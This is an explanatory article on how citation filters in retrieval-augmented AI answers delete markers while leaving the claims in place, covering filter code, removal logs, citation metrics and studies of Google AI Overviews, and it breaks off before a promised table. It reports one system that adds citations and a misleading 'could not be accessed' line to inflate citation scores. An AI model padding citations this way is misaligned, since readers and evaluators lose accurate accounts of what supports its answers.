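# Claims that remain in AI answers after their citations or sources are removed

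## How citations disappear while the sentences stay

Many AI systems that answer questions first search for documents or passages, called the retrieved sources, and give them to a language model along with the question. The model writes an answer from them and puts a citation marker, such as [2], beside the statements it attributes to source 2. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers take the markers as evidence, but models get enough of them wrong that many developers add a check. After the answer is written, a program or a second model tests each citation and deletes the ones that fail.

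Deleting a citation or its source usually leaves the sentence in place. Stripping means removing a citation marker or a source after the model has written the answer, without changing the prose. A claim is a single factual statement that someone could check on its own, and one sentence may hold several. A stripped claim is one that remains in the answer after all its citations have been removed. It looks the same as a claim that never had a citation.

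### Why a marker comes out so easily

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the usual way to add citations. The developer first decides whether the model can cite whole documents, passages or ranges of lines. The developer then gives each unit a fixed identifier, which the model receives with the text, and instructs the model to write that identifier between special characters wherever it relies on the unit. Software finds these markers in the finished answer and turns them into links or footnotes.

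The model writes each citation marker as text in the same stream as the sentence, and only the marker's position links the two. The guide's `strip_citations()` function takes the answer and a list of where each marker starts and ends. It removes the markers from last to first, because deleting an earlier one would shift the positions of the later ones, and joins the text on either side of each. The function receives no information about which claim a marker belonged to.

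Some services keep citations separate from the text of the answer. Parallel, which sells web research to developers, returns them as annotations, each with a web address and the start and end of the passage it supports. Deleting an annotation leaves the answer's text unchanged. Anthropic also returns citations as structured data and guarantees that each one points to a source that exists.

A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong passage. A source supports a claim when a careful reader would conclude that it states or implies the claim, which is much harder to test than whether the source exists. eCourtDate's *Citations*, the documentation of a chatbot service for courts, says that the service checks whether the number in a marker belongs to a retrieved passage, but not whether the passage supports the sentence. The documentation advises developers to show the passage so that readers can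 judge for themselves.

### The bridge answer

The following example is invented. A system retrieves five sources about a bridge and writes five sentences. A filter then tests the citations.

| Sentence in the answer | Marker | What the source contains | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) The bridge opened in 1932. | [1] | Supports the sentence | Marker stays |
| (2) It carries 40,000 vehicles a day. | [2] | Supports the sentence | Marker stays |
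| (3) It closed for repairs in 2021. | [7] | There is no source 7 | Marker deleted |
| (4) The repairs cost 12 million euros. | [3] | A repair cost of 9 million | Marker deleted |
| (5) Local shops lost less than the repairs cost. | [4] | Shop losses of 10 million, nothing about repair costs | Marker deleted |

All five sentences stay, two with citations and three without. Sentence 3 never had a source, and sentence 4 had a source that contradicts it. Sentence 5 is a dependent claim, which means it holds only if another claim in the same answer holds. A loss of 10 million is less than 12 million but more than 9 million, so if source 3 is right about the repairs, sentence 5 is false. Readers can't tell any of this from the final text.

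### How evidence gets removed

Sentence 3 is the simplest case. It lost its marker because the marker was numbered 7 and there are only five sources, a mismatch that a program can detect by counting.

A link checker finds dead links by requesting each cited web address and recording any error as a failure. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of the links did not resolve. The researchers then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links failed and had no archived copy, so those pages probably never existed. The archive misses some real pages, so a missing copy is strong evidence, but not proof, that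 the model invented the address.

The split between invented and expired links varied a lot by system. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep-research agent led to pages that had once been online. For four of OpenAI's search models, the figure was zero because none of the dead links had an archived copy. A builder who deletes both kinds without recording which was which loses useful information, since an expired page may well have contained what the answer attributes to it.

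Some pages work but block automated requests. Many academic publishers answer such requests with the error code 403. In a second set of questions, written by experts, between 6.6% and 17.0% of all links returned this code, and when Rao and colleagues checked the blocked pages with a real browser engine, 99.7% were live. Reddit, which supplied 18.2% of the links from GPT-5.1, also limits automated checks. Counting every Reddit link as dead would raise that model's failure rate from 8.5% to 26.7%. If a filter used that rule, about two-thirds of its deletions would involve Reddit pages that open normally, judging by the spot checks.

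Sentences 4 and 5 lost their markers to a support check. Here a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a source supports a claim, compares the two texts. Huawei (2025) released the code of a research agent that does this with a language model. The program sends citations to the model in batches and gets back a score for each, along with the passages in the source that bear on the claim. A score under 0.85 makes the citation invalid, and so does an empty list of passages. The program also searches the source for the passages the model returned. If it finds none of them for some citation, it repeats the request for the whole batch, and after three failed attempts it marks every citation in that batch invalid. A perfectly good citation can therefore go because the verifier misquoted the source of its neighbour. (Charts get gentler treatment: the code lifts any chart's score to at least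 0.85.)

A companion file from Huawei (2025) removes the citations. It copies the text between markers into a new paragraph and adds a marker back only where the citation is still valid. It also drops citations whose address differs from the one on record, links of an unsafe type, and adjacent citations that repeat the same page. When it removes a repeat, it keeps the copy with the higher score, so the claim still has its evidence. Counting deleted markers will therefore overstate the number of claims left without a citation wherever a filter removes duplicates.

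Other citation markers are lost because of how a program displays messages. Microsoft's *Bot messages with AI-generated content*, an older documentation page for the chat program Teams, sets a maximum of 10 citations per message. The newer version, *Enhance AI-generated bot messages*, allows 20 and lists an error for any message with more. A bot with 25 citations therefore has to split the message or drop five of them, even if all are sound. Microsoft also warns that Teams does not show a source whose number is missing from the message text, so deleting [4] from the text also hides the details of source 4.

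Developers sometimes want answers without citations. Microsoft's *Kill the [1]*, a post about the chatbot builder Copilot Studio, gives code for removing citations when readers don't have permission to open the sources or when uploaded files appear as a long block of raw text. The code removes the source list and the markers [1] to [6], and the post notes that it handles no markers above six. On the bridge answer, it would delete [1], [2], [3] and [4] but leave [7], the only marker without a source. eCourtDate's sample code drops any marker that lacks a matching citation record. When citations are switched off for a bot, there are no records, so the code drops every marker.

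Evidence can also disappear after the reader has the answer. When a court deletes a document from its chatbot's collection, eCourtDate keeps the document's identifier in old answers, but the identifier then leads to a "not found" error. A withdrawn source is one that someone deletes, retracts or judges unsound after an answer has used it.

An auditor shouldn't assume that a citation was removed from a sentence that lacks one, because the sentence may never have had one. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that Sonar, Perplexity's search model, visits about ten relevant pages per question and cites three or four. The pages it visits but doesn't cite leave no citation to remove. An auditor can tell whether a citation was removed or never existed only by checking the answer as it stood before the filter ran.

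### Vaquill's filter for lawyers

Vaquill sells AI research tools to lawyers. Vaquill's *Catching a Fabricated [N] Before It Reaches the Lawyer* describes a filter that runs after an answer is finished and before it appears on screen. The background is *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which a court sanctioned lawyers over a 2023 brief that cited cases a chatbot had made up.

A separate step first tries to match the answer's claims to the right sources and corrects the citation numbers it can. If every remaining citation is still out of range, the system prompts the model once for a new answer before the filter starts deleting citations.

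The program counts the retrieved sources and removes citation numbers outside that range. With five sources, it removes [7] and changes [2,7] to [2], but never changes a number from 1 to 5. The company calls this a zero-false-positive design, which is fair as long as the program's count matches the numbered list given to the model. The design is cautious because lawyers who caught the filter deleting good citations would stop trusting the ones that remain.

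Much of the work is cleaning up after a citation marker is deleted. The program also deletes the space before the marker, to avoid a double space, and any parentheses left empty. If the next word followed the marker without a space, the program keeps the space before the marker so that the words don't run together. These repairs are sensible, but they also remove the last visible signs of the citation.

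The program then checks block quotations, the indented passages that readers assume are a source's exact words. It looks for each one in the combined text of the retrieved sources and accepts an exact or close match. It skips very short fragments, which would match by accident, and the note and warning boxes that the model uses for its own remarks. If it finds no match, it removes the quotation formatting and leaves the text as ordinary prose. Because the program searches all the sources together, a genuine sentence from source 2 would pass even if the answer credited it to source 4.

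Turning a false quotation into prose removes the false impression of exact wording but leaves the claim in place. Suppose the bridge answer had contained a block quotation, found in none of the five sources, about engineers who had warned of cracks since 2015. After the filter, the cracks and the warning would appear as the answer's own claims, without the formatting that might have prompted a reader to look them up.

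This filter would delete only [7] from the bridge answer as it stands. Markers [3] and [4] are in range, so the 12 million figure would keep its citation to a source that gives 9 million. Vaquill leaves such errors to a separate verifier, which scores the answer afterwards. On some channels, such as email, a correction also changes the answer's status to "unverified".

### The clean_up_citation function in OmniThink

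OmniThink is a research program that writes long articles from web searches. A copy of its code that ZekunXi posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, contains a function called clean_up_citation. It does much the same job as the Vaquill marker check in about fifteen lines. For each answer it takes these steps:

1. It cuts the text off at "References:" and then at "Sources:", to get rid of any source list at the end.
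2. It deletes the label "Answer:" and any blank space at either end.
3. It finds the highest number in any marker of the form [n].
4. If that number exceeds the number of search results, it deletes a run of markers up to and including the highest.
5. It passes the text to a second function, which cuts away everything after the last complete sentence.

The fault is in step 4, where the loop begins at the number of search results instead of one higher. Sources are ordinarily numbered from 1, so with five results and a stray [7], the loop deletes [6] and [7] but also [5], which is the valid marker for the last source. If sources were numbered from 0, [5] would be out of range and deleting it would be correct, but the test that triggers the loop would then be wrong, because it leaves an answer unchanged when its highest marker is [5].

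The error appears only when another marker is out of range, so it is easy to miss in testing. It would not affect the bridge answer, which never cites source 5. If sentence 2 had cited [5], it would have lost that valid citation because of the invalid one in sentence 3. Starting the loop at the number of results plus one fixes the error.

Step 3 matches only a single number in brackets, so it misses grouped markers such as [2, 7], and the deletion in step 4 misses them too. The function called in step 5 then splits the group into [2] and [7], so the marker for the missing source still appears on the page.

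Step 1 can also delete the end of an answer that has no reference list. The Python command that searches for "References:" returns −1 when the word is absent, and cutting the text at position −1 removes its last character. The same happens with "Sources:". If an answer has neither heading and doesn't end in blank lines, it loses its last two characters of text.

For the bridge answer, those are the closing bracket and full stop of sentence 5, which now ends in "[4". Step 5 cuts the whole sentence because it is incomplete. Of the four sentences left, sentence 3 has lost its marker and has a stray space before its full stop, and sentence 4 still cites source 3. Step 5 would have cut a sound final sentence in the same way, so the removal of sentence 5 doesn't show good judgment. If the marker had come after the full stop, where OpenAI recommends putting it, sentence 5 would have lost only its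 marker.

### Thirty-six deletions, seven of them wrong

Unlike those two filters, one from legal research comes with a count of its mistakes. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to turn Italian tax-court judgments into structured records. Each record lists the statutes, rulings and legal principles that the court relied on. The model sometimes adds references that the judgment does not contain, so a filter compares the list with the judgment's text.

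It tries three tests in turn and keeps the reference as soon as one succeeds. The first looks for the reference's wording in the judgment, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. The second converts references on both sides to standard legal identifiers and compares those. The third looks for the document's number and then for its year within 100 characters of that number. Legal principles have no number or year, so it keeps a principle only if the wording appears in the judgment and the principle is on a list of 182 that two tax-law experts drew up.

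The same two experts checked the results on 50 judgments, from which the model had extracted 264 citations.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated citations | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Valid citations | 7 | 226 | 233 |
| Total | 36 | 228 | 264 |

By the usual standards this is a good filter. It cut the share of hallucinated citations from 11.7% to 0.9% and removed only 3.0% of the valid ones, though the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 5.3%. But seven of the 36 citations it deleted, or 19%, were valid, and that ratio matters more to someone looking at a gap where a citation used to be.

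In these figures, "hallucinated" also includes items that were not invented. Twenty of the 31 were supposed legal principles, and 12 of those were phrases that appear in the judgment but do not name a principle. The two that were not caught were made-up rulings that named the wrong court, but whose number and year happened to match figures in the judgment.

These rates apply only to checking whether a judgment mentions a reference. That is easier to settle than whether a source supports a sentence, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to a support check like Huawei's. The filter also works only on the list of references. Piccioli and colleagues left the records' free text, including a summary and an account of the judge's reasoning, unfiltered because checking it would take a second language model that might also hallucinate. If the model included an invented ruling in its summary, the filter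 can remove the ruling from the list but leave it in the summary.

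## Recording and counting the claims that lost support

To keep track of stripped claims, the builder has to start a record before the filter runs. The order of work is:

1. Split the answer into claims and number them.
2. Record which citation markers cover which claims.
3. Run the filter, and log every marker it removes along with the reason.
4. List the claims that have no marker left, and then the claims that depend on them.

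The builder should split the answer into claims only once, because the splitter is usually a language model and may divide the same text differently on a second run. If it does, the lists from before and after the filter won't match.

### Splitting the answer

Claimify, a method from Microsoft Research, takes three stages to split text cleanly into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how it processes each sentence together with some of the surrounding text. Selection drops sentences with nothing to check, such as advice, and removes opinion from the rest. Disambiguation looks for wording with more than one reading and checks whether the context settles the meaning. Decomposition then breaks what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

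The main difficulty is lost context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith spoke up for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find him opposing regulation of AI and mark it false. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore add the missing context to each claim and check whether the verdict changes. For about a fifth of Claimify's claims, either the verdict changed or the original evidence no longer supported the fuller version. Three other methods did slightly worse.

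Fewer problems appear when people simply read the claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims from a different splitter and found 13 that needed outside context and one that misstated the answer.

Restoring a claim's context can also add unsupported details. "The repairs cost 12 million euros", from the bridge answer, is unclear on its own, so a splitter might write "The 2021 repairs to the bridge cost 12 million euros". The year comes from sentence 3, whose citation pointed to nothing. A source with the right cost could then fail the check because it doesn't give the year. Claimify can put such additions in square brackets, which at least shows an auditor what the splitter added.

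A splitter may also correct the answer without being asked. If the answer gives a wrong figure for the repairs, the model may write 9 million in the claim instead, which hides the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones, and also to write standalone sentences. A model can't always do both. *PaperTrail* (2026) avoids this conflict by having the model record a standalone claim plus the exact stretch of the answer that expresses it. This record is better because an editor can later find the words that need changing.

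Some facts never reach the list of claims. In tests on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the checkable pieces of information. When Claimify can't resolve an ambiguity, it sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear part. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the model. Bulleted lists are a particular risk because an item like "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be advice or a report of what a company did, and the line that settles it may be too far up the page for Claimify to use. *Decomposed Entailment* stops at ten claims per answer, which would leave out most of the claims in a long report.

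These choices are reasonable for fact-checking, but in an audit they hide claims that have lost their citations or sources. The record should include every sentence, even those that yielded no claims.

### Matching markers to claims

Suppose three sentences describe the repairs and only the last ends in [3], though the marker may well cover all three. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of AI research systems, counts a claim as cited only if a marker directly follows it, so the first two sentences would count as uncited. If a filter then deletes [3], a log that follows this rule will show that one claim lost its citation, when three may have.

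When a sentence makes several claims, a citation can be matched to claims it wasn't meant to support. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) splits each sentence into claims and assigns all of the sentence's citations to every claim. In "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries 40,000 vehicles a day [2]", source 2 would have to support the opening date as well as the traffic figure.

A citation marker's position alone doesn't show how much text it covers. It is better to record this when the system writes the answer, as Parallel does with its annotations. Otherwise, the builder should choose one rule for deciding what each marker covers and document it, since the count of stripped claims depends on that rule.

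Two tables are a convenient way to store the result. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation matrix has a tick wherever a statement cites a source. The support matrix has a tick wherever a language model judged that a source supports a statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

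Stripping removes ticks only from the citation matrix. If a claim's row is now empty there but has a tick in the support matrix, a listed source supports the claim but the answer doesn't cite it. Building the support matrix takes a lot of work, though, because every statement must be compared with every source. The researchers ran about 80,000 comparisons, and in a check of 100, the model's labels had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels.

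### The removal log

For the bridge answer, the log would have three entries:

| Claim | Marker removed | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | [7] | No such source | None |
| 4 | [3] | Source gives a different figure | Claim 3, for the year |
| 5 | [4] | Source covers only half of the comparison | Claim 4 |

The reason for each removal is worth recording because nobody can reconstruct it later. It separates failed support from removals that don't count against the claim, such as duplicates and blocked requests. *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes a system that writes research papers, labels each reference as verified, mismatched, not found or unknown. The "unknown" label is worth copying, because without it a lookup that failed for technical reasons may be recorded as a missing source. Saving the source text that the verifier read also helps, since web pages change.

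Once the log shows which claims are removed, the builder can look for remaining claims that depend on them. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) studies such claims in answers to mathematics problems. In one example, the answer calculates the slope of a line in two ways and sets the results equal. An earlier kind of filter deleted the second slope but kept the step that sets the two equal.

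To avoid this, the researchers had GPT-4o draw a graph linking each claim to the claims it rests on. Their filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim needs. An auditor can follow the links in reverse, from a stripped claim to the claims that rest on it. The model sometimes draws more links than necessary, so the auditor's list may be too long, but that is safer than missing affected claims.

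Sentence 5 of the bridge answer would belong on that list even if it had kept its citation, because it relies on the 12 million figure from sentence 4. A more lenient verifier might have accepted the citation to source 4, which gives the shops' losses.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of all sentences that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of all citations that support their sentence. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. It computes both measures with a model that reads a passage and a sentence and returns 1 if the passage implies the sentence and 0 if not.

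To measure recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites and tests whether the combined text implies the sentence. A sentence scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails or has no citation. The answer's recall is the average of its sentence scores.

ALCE scores each citation for precision. A citation scores 1 if its sentence scored 1 for recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages can support it without that passage. For example, if a sentence cites [2], [4] and [5], and only the combination of [4] and [5] supports it, then [4] and [5] score 1 and [2] scores 0. If the three together don't fully support the sentence, all of them score 0, including any that support half of it.

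Filters also need to test passages together. Sentence 5 compares the shops' losses with the repair bill, so it needs a source for each. If source 3 had given a cost of 12 million, [3] and [4] would have supported the sentence together, but neither would have alone. A filter that checks citations one at a time would delete both and leave a supported sentence stripped.

ALCE's labels are good but not perfect. Measured against human judgments, they were right 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision.

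### How stripping changes the scores

Each sentence in the bridge answer counts as one claim here, and each began with one citation.

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 2/5 | 2/2 |
| Citation recall | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Share of stripped claims | 0/5 | 3/5 |

Precision rises from 40% to 100% even though the prose hasn't changed. Recall stays the same because a sentence with a bad citation and a sentence with no citation both score 0. Only the share of claims stripped of their citations shows what the filter did, and calculating it requires the log. That share also depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. Metropolitansky and Larson note that one could keep dividing a claim about a Californian plastic bag ban until reaching "California exists", so shares from different splitters are not comparable.

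When no sentence has more than one citation, the two standard scores together give the share of sentences that are uncited. Recall is supported sentences divided by all sentences, and precision is supported sentences divided by cited sentences, so recall divided by precision is the share of sentences that have a citation. For the filtered bridge answer, that share is 2/5, which leaves 3/5 uncited.

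The same pattern appeared in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for a research competition in which programs answer long questions from a collection of 553 million documents. The system built each sentence from a claim already tied to a source. A model then checked the citations and removed those that gave no support. In the team's own development tests, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 and recall stayed at 0.731.

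Dividing those scores suggests that about 21% of the sentences had no citation left. This is an estimate, because the system allowed up to three citations per sentence and gave half credit for partial support. The share was similar in the answers the team submitted for a different set of questions, where 1,948 of 8,003 sentences (24.3%) had no citation. The team lists this among the things that failed.

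Some scores exclude uncited claims. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) pairs each statement with the web address it cites and reports the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement. A claim whose citation has been removed forms no pair, so the filtered bridge answer would get a perfect score. The score is a fine guide to the links a reader can see, but a builder who tunes a filter to it can score very well by deleting every doubtful citation marker.

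AI products with similar citation accuracy can differ widely in how many of their statements lack support. In tests from August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that 79.1% of citations from GPT-5's deep-research mode were accurate, compared with 72.3% of YouChat's. But 12.5% of GPT-5's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, compared with 74.6% of YouChat's.

*ReportBench* (2025) does better on this point by extracting the uncited factual statements as a separate list. Its prompts produce one row for each URL a statement cites, so there can be more rows than claims.

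### Citations added for the scorer

A program can also raise its citation scores by adding markers. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to write fact-checking articles from a claim, a verdict and a set of sources. The contest averaged four automatic measures: agreement with a professional's article, citation precision, citation recall and coverage of the supplied sources.

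After the model writes the article, a program repairs badly formed citations. If the article mentions a source's file name without citing it properly, the program adds that citation as a separate sentence at the end. It also adds a sentence that lists the documents the system excluded before writing and describes them as "consulted but could not be accessed". The writing model never received these documents, and some of them were readable. The system excluded those because their text seemed too unlike the claim, which it judges mainly from the opening when a document is long.

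Truong and Tian say that they built the post-processing to improve the citation metrics and that it does not verify whether the evidence supports the sentence.

Their system came third of nine, with an average of 0.428 against 0.272 for the organizers' baseline. Nearly all of the gain came from coverage, which was 0.902 against 0.329, while agreement with the professional article was slightly lower than the baseline's. The gain can't all be attributed to the added citations, because the system also gave the model at least one sentence from every source it kept. The team used the same post-processing in every version it compared, so the separate effect of post-processing is unknown. Builders who report citation scores should give them for both before and after post-processing.

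### Letting software keep the reference list

Some bad citations arise because the model writes the reference list itself. FirstPrinciples, which develops AI tools for research, gave that job to a program called CitationRegistry. In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi compared both methods on 46 physics reports. A checker flagged 12 of 725 references when the model wrote the lists, including two that were entirely invented. It flagged 2 of 907 when the registry did, and neither was invented.

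The registry did little to reduce how often sources contradicted the text. The checker found contradictions in 65 of 3,293 claim-citation pairs (2.0%) before the change and 86 of 4,611 (1.9%) after it. A program can ensure that [4] links to a real paper with the right title, but the model still determines which sentence cites it. The comparison also used one run of each version, and the company had changed other parts of the system, such as retrieval.

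Szeider (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. The model searches DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, and passes on the identifier of the paper it chooses. Software then fetches the entry and writes it to a file, so the model never retypes a name or page number. Szeider compared this method with two alternatives on 104 vaguely worded citations, running the test three times.

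| Result | Web search | DBLP, model copies the entry | DBLP, software exports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Corrupted details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Incomplete details | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |

When the model no longer did the copying, there were no incomplete entries, but the rate of wrong papers hardly changed. Many of the requests were ambiguous, and Szeider expects that asking the user to clarify would prevent some of the wrong papers.

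Software can also show editors where a draft lacks a source. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, reports that limiting the model to supplied sources eliminated invented citations and left placeholders where sources were missing.

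## What a failed citation says about whether the claim is true

A citation can fail its check even though the claim is true. In the bridge answer, marker [3] failed because source 3 gives a repair cost of 9 million euros, not 12 million. Here are four possible explanations, all invented:

| Case | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| The claim is false | The repairs cost 9 million, as in source 3 |
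| The claim is true, but the answer cites the wrong source | Source 3 has an early estimate, and source 2 has the final bill of 12 million |
| The claim is true, but no retrieved source states it | The final bill appears only in city accounts that the search didn't find |
| The verifier is mistaken | Source 3 gives 9 million for the steelwork and 12 million in total, and the verifier missed the total |

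The removal log would have the same entry in every case. Even if the verifier made a mistake, the claim could still be false, because source 3 could be wrong.

### Response failure and citation failure

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes two problems that a filter usually treats as one. Response failure means that no combination of the retrieved sources supports the answer. Citation failure means that the retrieved sources support the answer, but the ones the model cites don't fully support it.

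The paper's example is a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that the capital is Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure, whatever the model cites. If the model answers "28 March 2004" but cites documents 3 and 4, that is a citation failure, because the reader also needs document 2 to confirm that Kinshasa is the capital.

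Citation failure corresponds to the table row in which the answer cites the wrong source. Response failure depends on what the search found, so it covers both false claims and true claims that no retrieved source states. A builder can tell the two failures apart by comparing the claim with every retrieved source, as the support matrix in *DeepTRACE* does. Telling a false claim from a true one whose source the search missed usually takes evidence from outside the retrieved sources.

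Citation failure is common when an answer draws on several documents. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions that each came with about 20 documents. They knew in advance the right answer to each question and which documents were needed to prove it, and they scored citations only in correct answers. When one document was enough, all but the smallest models cited it almost every time. On one set of questions that needed two to four documents, GPT-5.2 did best but still left out 13% of the necessary ones on average. Llama-3.3-70B left out about half.

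The models were better at citing the document that contained the answer than the documents for earlier steps. In the Kinshasa example, a model would cite document 4 but leave out document 2. So if a claim combines several sources, a failed citation may only mean that one of them wasn't cited.

### Two measurements of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results, with links to web pages. The answers in the two studies below still had their links, but the results show how many claims would fail a check of whether the linked pages support them.

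Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims: no cited page mentioned 7.0%, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Only about a quarter of the unsupported claims were outright contradicted.

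Part of the 11.0% comes from the method, although human annotators agreed with all 60 failures they checked. The researchers did not collect social media and video pages, which made up about 14% of the links. If those pages supported every claim they could, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran the other study at the request of the New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled. This let Oumi judge both whether an overview answered the question correctly and whether the cited text supported its claims. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, breaks down 4,876 claims from 1,609 overviews:

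| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in correct answers | 63% | 29% | 92% |
| Claims in incorrect answers | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| All claims | 67% | 33% | 100% |

About 88% of the unsupported claims (29 of 33 percentage points) were in answers that Oumi judged correct. The share that were true could be higher or lower, because Oumi judged only the answer to the question asked. If the question were when the bridge opened, an overview that gave the right year would count as correct even if it added a wrong repair cost. An incorrect answer can also contain true claims. The overviews averaged three claims each, so Oumi probably didn't check most of the claims for truth.

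Accuracy can rise while support falls. Oumi tested the overviews in late 2025, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, and again in early 2026 with Gemini 3. Among the 158 questions with usable results from both rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% of the 158. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), which reprints the New York Times article, instead gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. By Webb's breakdown, those shares would be about 42% and 60%.

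### Why one study found 11% and the other 33%

The two studies used very different questions. Just over half of the trending searches were about sports, a subject with plenty of news coverage. SimpleQA is harder than its name suggests because it consists of questions that at least one AI model got wrong in a preliminary test, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

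Oumi also checked claims against less text. Many links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage, and Oumi used only those passages, while Xu and colleagues used the main text of each page. If the repair cost appeared two paragraphs below the linked passage, the claim would pass their check but fail Oumi's.

The size of a claim probably also affects how often it counts as supported. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims from each overview and Oumi extracted three, seemingly in part because Oumi checked whole sentences. A sentence with three facts fails if any of them is unsupported. If each fact had an 89% chance of being supported, independent of the others, all three would be supported only about 70% of the time. That is close to Oumi's 67%, though neither study tested whether this explains the gap.

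Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the New York Times that Oumi's study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. In a statement to The Deep View for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), Google also objected to using one AI to grade another.

The objection that the questions are unrepresentative is fair, and the one-third figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary searches. SimpleQA's wrong reference answers matter less, because they could change which answers Oumi counted as correct, but the support check doesn't use them. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about three points of their usual result on Google's corrected version of the test. The objection to AI graders applies equally to the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found.

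Neither study had access to everything Gemini read. Google's *AI features and your website* says that the company's models identify more supporting pages while generating a response, so a link may lead to a page that the claim didn't come from. A model can also write a claim first and look for a source afterwards, which is called post-rationalization. In either case, a true claim could appear beside a page that doesn't support it.

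### The same conclusion with good and bad citations

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 specialist question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange to ten models with web search. They collected the cited pages where they could and had a language model score how faithfully each citing sentence reflected its page. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed. Most pages either fully supported the sentence or didn't support it at all. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model.

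The researchers describe many of the failed claims as fabricated, but they compared the claims only with the cited pages. They did not check whether the claims were true.

When asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed. The models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed. Because the conclusion was the same, its truth can't explain the difference in failure rates. This is a single question that the researchers chose as an illustration, but more broadly, differences between providers accounted for 88% of the variation in the models' failure rates.

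A citation that passes does not prove the claim either. Seo and colleagues found that 27.1% of citations led to a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The New York Times article describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the three linked pages, a Wikipedia article, contained both years, so a verifier that found only the passage with 1987 would have passed the false claim.

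### Working out the probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a claim is true after its citation has failed. The inputs are the share of all claims that are true, the rate at which citations fail for true claims, and the rate at which they fail for false claims.

Suppose that 90% of a system's claims are true, and that citations fail for 20% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 claims, 900 are true, and 180 of those have a failed citation. Another 100 are false, and 60 of those have one. That makes 240 failures, of which 180 involve true claims:

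P(true | citation failed) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

A failed citation lowers the probability that the claim is true from 90% to 75%. Citations fail three times as often for false claims as for true ones, but true claims are nine times as common, so most failed citations still belong to true claims.

In Oumi's figures for real answers, about 32% of claims in correct answers lacked support, compared with about half in incorrect answers, so the ratio was about 1.6 instead of 3. If a claim lacked support, the probability that it came from a correct answer would fall slightly, from 92% to 88%. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded and describe whole answers.

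The type of failure makes a big difference. The next table divides the same 240 invented failures into three groups.

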